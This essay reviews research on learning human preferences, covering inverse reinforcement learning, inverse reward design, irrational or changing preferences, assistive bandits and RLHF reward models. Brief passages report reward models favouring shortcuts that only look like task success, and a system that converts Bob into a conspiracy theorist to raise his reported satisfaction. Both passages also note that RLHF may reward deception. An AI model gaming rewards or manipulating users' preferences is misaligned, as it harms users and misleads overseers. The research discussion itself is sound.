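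Other people's behaviour can partly make up for missing data about one person. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) considers commuters who care differently about speed, cost and crowding. A planner who wants to close a train line has to predict how each commuter will travel instead, although none of them has tried every route. The method assumes that everyone's choices combine a few shared patterns, and uses data from the whole group to estimate how one person would behave in places she has never been. It transferred to new environments with smaller losses than the methods it was compared with. It should work less well for someone whose tastes are unusual in the places she hasn't been.

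The clearest success in a new task comes from language models. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards from worked solutions to questions in school mathematics, medicine and science. They then had a language model write 16 answers to each new question and used a learned reward to pick one. This beat picking at random by 1.9 to 13 percentage points in all 18 combinations they tried, including 12 in which the reward came from a different subject. Rewards learned from medical questions helped with school mathematics as much as rewards learned from mathematics.

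These rewards probably transferred so well because sound reasoning is much the same in medicine and mathematics, and almost everyone who asks a question wants it. Preferences for short answers, or for caution over encouragement, vary more between people and subjects. Even these rewards sometimes kept rising during training while the share of correct answers did not.

Much of the recent work in robotics aims at general-purpose reward models, which use visual input to rate how well a robot is doing. *RoboReward* (2026) tests how well 22 models that take images and text as input can do this across many robots and tasks. *Robometer* (2026) tests a reward model on 976 recordings that include three kinds of robot body absent from its training data. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that its rewards still worked when objects, their positions or the camera angle changed, while earlier reward models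 failed badly.

All three focus mainly on whether the robot is getting the job done, but people also care how it does the job. *Position* (2026) compared three leading robot reward models with the judgements of human evaluators on real robot videos. The models gave too much reward to sloppy or unsafe behaviour, and to shortcuts that only looked like finishing the task. The paper attributes this to the training data, since researchers usually throw away recordings of failures. Showing the models videos of failures brought their scores closer to people's. Tests can also lack failures. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a test that contains only steady, successful demonstrations can't distinguish a model that recognises progress from one that merely tracks elapsed time.

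As of late 2026, learned rewards can often still work when the surroundings change but the goal stays the same. Rewards based on a widely shared standard sometimes also work on new subjects. There is much less evidence that one person's preferences about how to do things, learned in one task, transfer to another.

### Lava

A designer who can't make a reward work everywhere could still make the assistant careful where the reward might be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this for hand-written rewards. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that must reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt paths. The robot then encounters lava, which she didn't consider when writing the reward.

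A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight in. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants, and assumes that she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If θ is the true reward and θ̃ the one she wrote, then

P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ · φ(θ̃))

where φ(θ̃) is how much of each feature, such as dirt or grass, the robot encounters when it follows θ̃ in the training environment. The number β sets how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a belief about θ.

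The training environment has no lava, so the amount of lava in φ(θ̃) is zero whatever she writes. The true value of lava is multiplied by that zero and drops out of the formula. The robot therefore learns something about how she feels about grass, but its belief about lava doesn't change.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, each square of dirt is worth −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava. The detour crosses six squares of dirt.

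| True value of lava | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |
| Worst case | −2 | 4 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible reward functions still drives through the lava, because averaging discards its uncertainty about which one is right. Averaging had the same effect in the deployment phase of the 2016 game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, so it avoids the lava.

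They tested this on maps in which lava covered 5% of the squares. The cautious robot avoided lava much more often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could head into lava because the classifier had labelled it as the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to use behaviour planned from the labels instead of the raw readings. The cautious robot's reasoning also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree. Alice's reward relied on one of them, but a reward that relied on the other would have led to the same behaviour in training. The robot therefore headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

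The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". If the strange square in the table is really worth 10, going round it earns 4 instead of 18.

A cautious robot also needs a reference point to measure its options against. Adding the same amount to every option's features can change which option has the best worst case, though not which has the best average. The researchers considered measuring each option against staying put, but that makes a very uncertain robot do nothing. Measuring against typical behaviour in training worked best, perhaps because the new maps were so similar to the old ones. The robot's set of possible rewards still has to include something close to the true one. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no weighted sum of the three that describes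 what Alice wants. Alice was simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the formula describes real designers' mistakes.

The method can be extended to learned rewards, because one of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations and runs ordinary IRL on them. An assistant that had watched the woman make coffee could therefore recognise that it knew nothing about her attitude to financial risk. If asked to look after her savings, it would probably leave them in a deposit account. That could cost her decades of growth if she would happily have accepted some bad years for better returns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions, and one question might be enough here.

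## Do more tasks help when people err or have no settled preferences?

Asking the woman about financial risk would settle the matter only if she knew the answer and her reply reflected it. The theorems about identifying rewards make a similar assumption about behaviour. Enough well-chosen tasks can identify what someone wants if the model of human behaviour is right and the person has one stable reward. But people put off work that matters to them, misjudge risks, try things to see whether they like them, and change their minds.

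### Coffee, tea or juice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about someone without knowing how rational she is. They split the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of her reasoning, including her biases. The observer sees only π, so any pair of planner and reward that produces π fits the evidence.

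Suppose the woman always picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and coffee over juice. Here are three explanations:

| Her planner | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Best drink to make for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks the lowest reward | −2 | −1 | 0 | Juice |
| Follows a fixed list of choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

The rational, anti-rational and indifferent planners all predict every choice correctly, but they imply different ways for an assistant to help. Offering her more drinks doesn't show which planner is right. If she picks juice over water, the rational explanation gives water a value below 0, the anti-rational one gives it a value above 0, and the indifferent one adds an entry to its fixed list. Whenever a planner and a reward fit her behaviour, the opposite planner and the opposite reward fit it too, in every environment. The ambiguity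 about filling kettles was milder because one morning in a hotel could remove it.

The assistant can't avoid this problem by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem implying that, whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits her behaviour. If one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the assistant can't tell which is which, making the wrong one loses 2. Choosing by coin toss gives an average loss of 1, and no other method guarantees a lower average.

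### Two minus signs

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational explanation as far-fetched and choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann tested choosing this way, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent explanation is hardly longer than that program, because it adds only a reward of zero. An explanation that gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does is nearly as short. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. The anti-rational version of the true explanation adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the true one.

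These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect, and the observer can't infer these sizes from the policy without first deciding what counts as a mistake. The argument for this conjecture is informal, but even if it fails, the observer can't use simplicity to distinguish the person's reward from its opposite.

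### What an observer has to assume

An observer therefore needs some assumption about the planner or the reward that it can't derive from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people share some of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Even the weak assumption that people choose better things more often than worse ones rules out the anti-rational explanation. The Boltzmann formula includes this assumption.

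Seeing how a person's brain reaches a decision might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him, think from his confident play that he has the better hand, and call so that he wins. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which reward she had, but they would first have to know what the parts of her brain represent.

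Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so observing many tasks seems promising. But this assumption is not enough on its own, because someone who always picks the worst option also plans the same way everywhere. They therefore either told the system the rewards in some tasks or had it start by assuming that people are rational.

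The system received 8,000 demonstrations from simulated people moving around grids. Some people were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged how likely their moves were to go wrong. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner earned using the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person.

| Human model | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
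| Assume a perfectly rational person | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. Thousands of demonstrations were almost useless without a starting assumption, but a rough one was enough to make them useful.

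The comparison favors the learned models, though, because every row used a neural network that planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm for a near-rational person, the inferred rewards were better for all six kinds of person who acted without random noise, even though five of the six were biased. With noisy people, the exact algorithm was much less reliable, and its score fell below 10% for two kinds. They also point out that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. An assistant that had learned exactly how the woman misjudges her mornings might still misinterpret how she invests.

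### An unfinished paper

A slightly wrong human model is a more practical danger than an assistant designed to allow for the possibility that its user wants the opposite of what she chooses. Few people would build such an assistant.

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone, also called Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never. An assistant that assumes she is rational, apart from random mistakes, therefore treats each idle day as evidence that she doesn't care about the paper. By the sixth day, it assigns a very high probability to this. When she writes the paper, it attributes the whole sequence to randomness and returns to roughly its original estimate. An assistant whose model allows for people giving too much weight to immediate costs never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

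A wrong reward can also predict behaviour almost perfectly. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, a model in which she enjoys the work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a slightly flawed model of her real plan could easily do worse, so a system that learns only to predict behaviour may infer the wrong reward.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming that people were Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference far more than their irrationality did. When the robot knew the kind of irrationality, some kinds made rewards easier to infer. One simulated person could look only four steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. A robot that assumed she had seen both would conclude that the nearby reward was not much worse than the distant one.

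Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard human models can tolerate when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds a reward with the right best policies if the person takes the best actions most often, however else she behaves. But it ranks all policies correctly only if it is wrong about nothing except the value of β. Neither learner can tolerate any error in the discount factor or in how actions lead to outcomes.

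Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then asked how far the inferred reward could be from the true one when the model is misspecified. Their measure of the distance between two rewards is 0 when both rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one reverses the other's order. An error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5, which means the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

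Over long delays, a small error in the assumed discount factor becomes a large error in the inferred value of a payoff. Suppose the woman has a daily discount factor of 0.99, and she gives up 30 today for something worth 100 to her in 100 days. The payoff is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37, to her now, so it is a good trade. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.98 would value a payoff of 100 at only about 13 now. To explain her choice, it has to conclude that the payoff will be worth at least 226 to her when it arrives.

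More tasks do help with this kind of error. If she later refuses to give up 80 for the same payoff in 30 days, her refusal conflicts with the assistant's estimate that the payoff is now worth at least 123 to her. The assistant can then reconsider its discount factor, if the designer has allowed it to.

Skalse and Abate also proved that two people with opposite rewards can behave almost identically. With β = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the observed frequencies would make one look like the other. That mistake matters little here because neither person would much mind getting the wrong drink, though the measure of how far apart their rewards are doesn't account for how much is at stake. The mistake becomes serious if a later task magnifies the difference.

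### Ten people and a lunar lander

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too found that a small error in the human model can cause a huge error in the reward, but their construction gives the person biases about exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. They then assumed, roughly, that as the reward for tea rises, someone who has come to prefer tea never switches back to coffee. Under a precise version of this condition,

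E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

Here θ̃ denotes the inferred reward parameters and θ* the true ones. D measures how far the human model's predictions are from the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations she encounters, and c is larger when her behaviour depends more sharply on θ. Halving D halves the bound, so better human models should make the inferred parameters more accurate.

The researchers checked this with 10 people who flew a simulated lunar lander. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the landing pad's location from a policy that imitated them. As the researchers moved the human model from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, the estimate of the location improved steadily, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the estimate.

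Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single reward fits the data best, and that it measures the distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards lead to opposite policies. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, such as the location of the pad, so there were few ways for a strange reward to fit equally well. The bound is much more reassuring for an assistant that has to infer where someone wants to land than for one that has to learn a broad set of general preferences, where many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

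Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data. For example, Alice could tell the assistant that she cares about the paper. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats comparisons, corrections and statements as further kinds of choice. These go wrong in different ways, so a procrastinator's words can correct the impression her idleness gives. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, what someone says is part of her policy, and an anti-rational person would also say the opposite of what she wants. Alice's words therefore help only if the assistant assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable but isn't something more data can establish.

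### The coffee she gave up on

So far the human has known what she wants, even when she pursues it badly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies someone who has to learn what she wants from experience. A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the human asks the assistant for an option, but the assistant may choose a different one. She then experiences the reward, which the assistant never sees.

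If the person already knew her preferences and only made random slips, the assistant could simply give her whatever she had asked for most often, and its total expected loss would stay finite however long they continued.

The same assistant can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose the woman's usual coffee is worth 0.5 to her every morning. A new coffee makes a good cup, worth 1, on 80% of mornings and a bad cup, worth 0, on the rest, so it averages 0.8. If her first cup of the new coffee is bad, she goes back to her usual one and never asks for the new one again. An assistant that follows her requests keeps serving the usual coffee, and she loses an average of 0.3 a morning. Ten years of observation would only make the assistant more certain that she prefers the usual coffee.

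An assistant that knows she is learning would sometimes make the new coffee anyway. Chan and colleagues proved that if she most often asks for the option that has been best on average so far, the assistant can make the share of mornings on which she gets the wrong coffee shrink towards zero. It does this by continuing to try every option, but more and more rarely, and otherwise making what she has requested most.

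They also found that good learners are not always the easiest people to help. Someone who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same coffee after a good cup and a different one after a bad cup. Alone, she abandons even her best coffee whenever a cup of it is bad. But the assistant can tell from each request whether the last cup was good, so it can choose as well as if it had tasted the coffee itself.

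In general, her requests have to carry enough information about which option is best. With four options, an assistant that is wrong at most 10% of the time needs at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits of this information.

Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to assist simulated people over 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much total reward the assistant added or removed.

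| How the person learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she knows her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

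In four of the five cases, an assistant that wrongly assumed she knew her preferences left her worse off than no assistant. The near-optimal learner's figure is negative even under the right model because training was imperfect. If the assistant had simply copied her, she would have done as well as she did without it.

In another version, the assistant decided in each round whether to act or let the human choose. It first had her try the options evenly, because her choices could not give it evidence until she had done so. It then watched what she picked, and finally took over and chose the option it judged best.

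All of these people were simulated by simple programs, and Chan and colleagues don't know how closely real learners resemble those programs. Someone might also avoid the new coffee because she dislikes uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to such people by letting the assistant see how variable each option is.

In the assistive bandit, unlimited rounds largely solve the problem of people not knowing their preferences, as long as they can try every option repeatedly. The woman can do this with four coffees in a week, but not with pensions, because she can't retire repeatedly to compare them.

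### "Money"

Even in the bandit, each coffee has a fixed average worth that the woman gradually discovers. Stuart Armstrong objects to the assumption, common in work on assistance games, that a true θ exists to be found. In his view, a person has partial models of the world and, within each, clear preferences that work in familiar situations. The person's "true" reward depends partly on how these are combined.

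He imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. They answer "money" and confirm it when the AI asks whether they are sure. If people knew their θ, the AI could take this answer as final and pursue money regardless of the consequences. If the answer only sums up how the person thinks in ordinary situations, the AI should ask about unusual ones, such as whether they would still want a fortune if they could buy nothing with it and everyone despised them.

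An assistance game can take "money" less literally. A robot using inverse reward design would treat it like a reward function that an engineer wrote without thinking of lava, and would stay uncertain about the cases the person hadn't considered. But the method would still assume that each case already has a right answer.

If she makes up her mind while answering, the questions help determine her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. Two assistants that asked her the same questions in different orders might infer different reward functions, and further questions wouldn't necessarily show that either was wrong.

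### Retiring at 60 or 67

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and adds that these preferences can be incomplete. The woman may have no preference between retiring at 60 on a small pension and at 67 on a larger one, yet not find them equally good. If she did find them equally good, another £10 a month on either pension would make her prefer that option, and for many people it wouldn't.

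A reward function can't express this, because it gives each option a single number, so one option must be better or the two must be equal. One alternative in the paper is to give each option a range. If retiring at 60 is worth between 4 and 8 and retiring at 67 between 5 and 7, she prefers neither, even if 0.1 is added to one of them.

She will still choose something when she has to, and an assistant that assumes a single number describes her preference will treat her hesitation as noise. Offering her many slightly different pensions could reveal that no single number fits her choices, but it couldn't give her the preference she lacks.

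More tasks are more useful when a preference depends on context. If a person buys cheap beans for herself and good ones for guests, the designer can include the presence of guests in the state, and the assistant can learn both habits by watching her in both situations. But the assistant can then infer less about one situation from her choices in another.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. It proposes that a general assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant, negotiated by everyone affected. These standards could cover cases where a person has no preference, for example by requiring the assistant to explain two pensions without choosing one. They wouldn't specify how someone takes their coffee, so the assistant would still have to learn some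 preferences from each person.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An assistant can also change what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the assistant's action a affect the human's θ as well as the state of the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the paper's example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to normal. When Bob is normal, he never wants to be shown such material, even if he became a believer, but once he believes, he always wants to be shown it, even if he stopped believing.

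A natural objective is to add up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob is still his normal self when he judges it, and each later one scores 100 because by then he is a believer. If doing nothing scores 0, ten steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

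Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he is already a believer when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him a believer. Planning over a shorter period can weaken some of the system's incentives to influence people but create others.

Watching Bob in more tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because the system isn't missing any information. It can know exactly what each Bob wants and how to turn one into the other, and still no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can't determine which Bob to trust, since changing the story while keeping the numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the system were introducing Bob to exercise, which he hated at first and then loved, many people would want it to continue.

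"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways of defining what an assistant should do when preferences change. Each one either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that, in many settings, the assistant can only do nothing.

An observer who arrives later also cannot tell from Bob's new behaviour alone whether he now wants conspiracy theories or the system has made him act against preferences that haven't changed. This ambiguity follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's split between planner and reward.

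Recent work on assistants that can follow changing goals mostly leaves this problem open. The guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2026 doesn't cover an assistant whose actions change θ. When a shopper wants one cake, it seems harmless to judge the shopping system in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* by how many of her current goals it satisfies. But an assistant trained to maximise the same count over several years could score higher by steering her towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

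Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count. In another of their examples, a user with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. A friend might refuse at first, ask what had changed if she asked again, and eventually give in.

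## Do preference comparisons and language models learn preferences that generalise?

General-purpose chatbots look like the best counterexample to the argument that adapting to someone in one task doesn't teach an assistant what people want in others. If the woman who buys cheap coffee beans asked one to look after her savings, it would probably begin by asking when she needed the money and how she would feel about losing some of it in a bad year. If she said she wouldn't own tobacco shares, it could warn her that an ordinary index fund might hold some. It could do all this without having seen her make coffee or choose an investment. The same chatbot could also help her write a letter of condolence, and would probably leave out jokes.

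None of the assistants trained in Minecraft or Overcooked could do anything like this. Chatbots can do it because their training is much broader. They first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing and then learn from judgements about which of two responses is better.

### Which of two is better?

Recognising good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it. Few people could steer a robot with many joints through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games from such comparisons. They turned the comparisons into a reward function with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

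P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers a to b, and r is the reward the model assigns to each. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and two options.

Suppose people choosing between answers to a question about making coffee prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C equally often. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that the rewards for A and B differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, as do those for B and C, so C can have a reward of 0, B 1.1 and A 2.2. The model then predicts that people would prefer A to C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

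In the 2017 experiments, people compared video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, while the agent practised. The reward of a clip was the sum of the rewards at each step. A neural network adjusted the reward function to fit people's choices, and the agent trained on the latest version. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, because even an easy comparison sometimes gets a careless answer. With this assumption, a predicted 90% chance that a person will choose a particular clip becomes 86%.

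The contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. The agents learned most of the tasks from this feedback without seeing the real reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviour such as the backflip.

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can act only by stating preferences. But they learned a separate reward for each task and told the contractors in a sentence or two what the task was. Like the people who built assigned houses in Minecraft, the contractors were given someone else's goal, so a reward learned from their judgements, such as one for backflips, contains nothing about what they themselves wanted.

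RLHF applies the same method to language models. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y, and gives the response a score r(x, y). Developers then train the language model to increase

E[r(x, y)] − c · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is a copy from before this stage. KL measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses, and c sets how strongly that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange responses that the reward model was not trained to score.

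One reward model now scores responses to every kind of prompt, including requests for recipes, contracts and letters of condolence, which is the important change from 2017. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the comparisons come from many tasks, so a preference that matters in all of them, such as a dislike of invented facts, has many chances to appear.

### Alice's pie

RLHF first learns a reward and then trains a policy to maximise it, whereas an assistance game does both at once. Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained why this matters when he discussed the paper in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

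In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot should make the crust now, ask her about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A system with one module for learning what Alice wants and another for acting on it can't form this plan, because the acting module can't ask questions or plan around what the system will learn later.

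Suppose the right pie is worth 3 to Alice if it is ready on time and 2 if it is late, and the wrong pie is worth nothing. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can either guess, which is worth 1 on average, or wait for her, which is worth 2. A robot that makes the crust while it waits gets 3. Shah says that alternating between the learning and acting modules, ten steps at a time, doesn't solve the problem, because the modules still don't share information.

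He gives two other advantages of combining them. The robot can learn from Alice while it helps her, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients. It can also avoid pointless questions, like the assistants that weigh the value of information. A robot built only to learn her reward function might ask where she would hide if Martians landed. A robot that also plans its actions can put off that question until Martians are on their way.

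The tiresome questions are useful for learning general preferences, though. RLHF is closer to the robot that asks about Martians, because developers collect comparisons on many kinds of prompts before any particular user arrives.

Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from how it behaves afterwards. Training on people's comparisons can produce a system that acts like the robot in the pie example. If annotators prefer responses that ask about the filling, the chatbot will learn to ask. The reward model doesn't change during the conversation, but the chatbot can still respond to what Alice tells it. Solving the assistance game directly is much harder, but *AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as a promising alternative to RLHF, partly because RLHF can reward deceptive behaviour. The paper's assistant helped far more in Minecraft than one fine-tuned to imitate people.

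### What a language model already knows

Preference comparisons alone can't explain why chatbots are so general, because even a million comparisons would not cover most of the situations that users describe. Much of the generality that comparisons don't explain must come from the first stage of training, on text.

*Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, describes a "very naive" plan that people discussed in the 2010s. The plan was to run IRL on a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI to maximise it. People saw many problems with this plan, and the retrospective presents cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an attempt to address some of them.

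Pretraining uses the same record, but trains the model to predict the next piece of text rather than to infer a reward function. To predict well, the model has to learn a lot about what people want, because so much of what they write is about getting it or failing to get it. This knowledge then works as a prior. When annotators prefer a tactful response in fifty conversations about work, a model that already has a concept of tact needs to learn only that tact is good, and doesn't have to learn separately what a tactful letter of condolence would look like.

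Pretraining helps with several of the problems that narrower assistants had. The robot arm that people pushed away from their bodies had no feature for its distance from a person, so no number of pushes could teach it to keep away from people. A language model has features for almost anything that people have a word for. Shah says he couldn't write a program that recognises irony, but that a model trained on internet text may well have the concept, which designers could then try to use in a reward function.

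Text may help with the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes. People often write about their mistakes. They regret putting off a paper, laugh at themselves for filling the wrong kettle, and warn their friends about bad investments. Text therefore contains many of the shared judgements about irrationality that a record of actions leaves out, though an observer still has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

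The physical world holds similar information. In other research that Shah described on TalkRL, a robot infers what people want from the way they have left things. A vase is easy to break and hard to repair, so an intact vase suggests that someone has taken care not to knock it over. The robot needs a model of how vases behave, but it doesn't need to watch anyone. It also assumes that people are roughly rational, so it might infer from food aid budgets that rich countries care only slightly about hunger elsewhere. Shah thinks this would accurately describe what those countries do, but perhaps isn't what we would want the robot to learn. Text at least includes what people say they ought to do, though a model then has to determine how much weight to give it.

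A prior about people in general can look like knowledge of one person. Suppose a language model has learned that 70% of people in the woman's position prefer cautious investments, and that cautious investors are 1.2 times as likely as others to buy cheap beans. Evidence that she buys cheap beans raises its estimate that she is cautious from 70% to about 74%. Predicting caution would be right for most people like her, but the estimate for her is based almost entirely on data about other people.

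### Tests on unfamiliar preferences

If training on comparisons teaches a reward model what people want, the model should also work for requests unlike those in its training data. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adjust to what different users ask for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in how formal, detailed, technical, objective and well organised they were. They also wrote four versions of the request, each best answered by a different response. One version of a question about the meaning of "armed robbery" asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

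A reward model that ignored these differences and always ranked the four responses in the same order would pick the best one for 25% of the versions. The highest score was 49%. When the models had to choose between only two responses, where chance is 50%, the best model was right 70% of the time. Two models trained by a method that skips the separate reward model scored about 55%, so they hardly took the request into account.

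These are poor results for a test that states the user's preference in the prompt, but they are limited evidence. The model with the best score on pairs had only 8 billion parameters, and the reward models behind the leading chatbots may be much better. Language models also wrote the requests and responses and did most of the checking, while people inspected a fifth of the tasks. Still, the results suggest that many reward models are better at recognising what a good answer usually looks like than at judging whether an answer gives people what they asked for.

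*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tests how well reward models represent each of six kinds of preference, instead of giving each model one overall score, and finds that the models often have difficulty capturing several kinds at once.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied a different kind of change by training reward models on one collection of comparisons and testing them on others meant to measure the same thing. Three collections were about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, but they differed in their prompts, in their response styles and in how they were labelled. In most experiments, a small model supplied the training labels for a larger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

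The standard method did almost as well as it could on the collection it was trained on, falling 1.0 point short of a large model trained on the original labels. On the other collections, the shortfall was 6.4 points. The small model's mistakes caused 1.2 of those points, and the other 5.2 would have remained even if the large model had learned from the original labels, so better labelling of the same collection would not have removed them. "Helpful" evidently means something slightly different in each collection, or looks different enough to confuse the models.

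Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the larger model for changing too much of what it had learned in pretraining. During training, they compared its internal activations for each response with those of a frozen copy:

loss = preference loss + λ · average ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of the copy, and λ for the strength of the penalty. In one experiment, a larger model trained without the penalty beat its small teacher by 1.7 percentage points on the original collection and 1.5 on another. With the penalty, the margins were 3.6 and 8.2 points.

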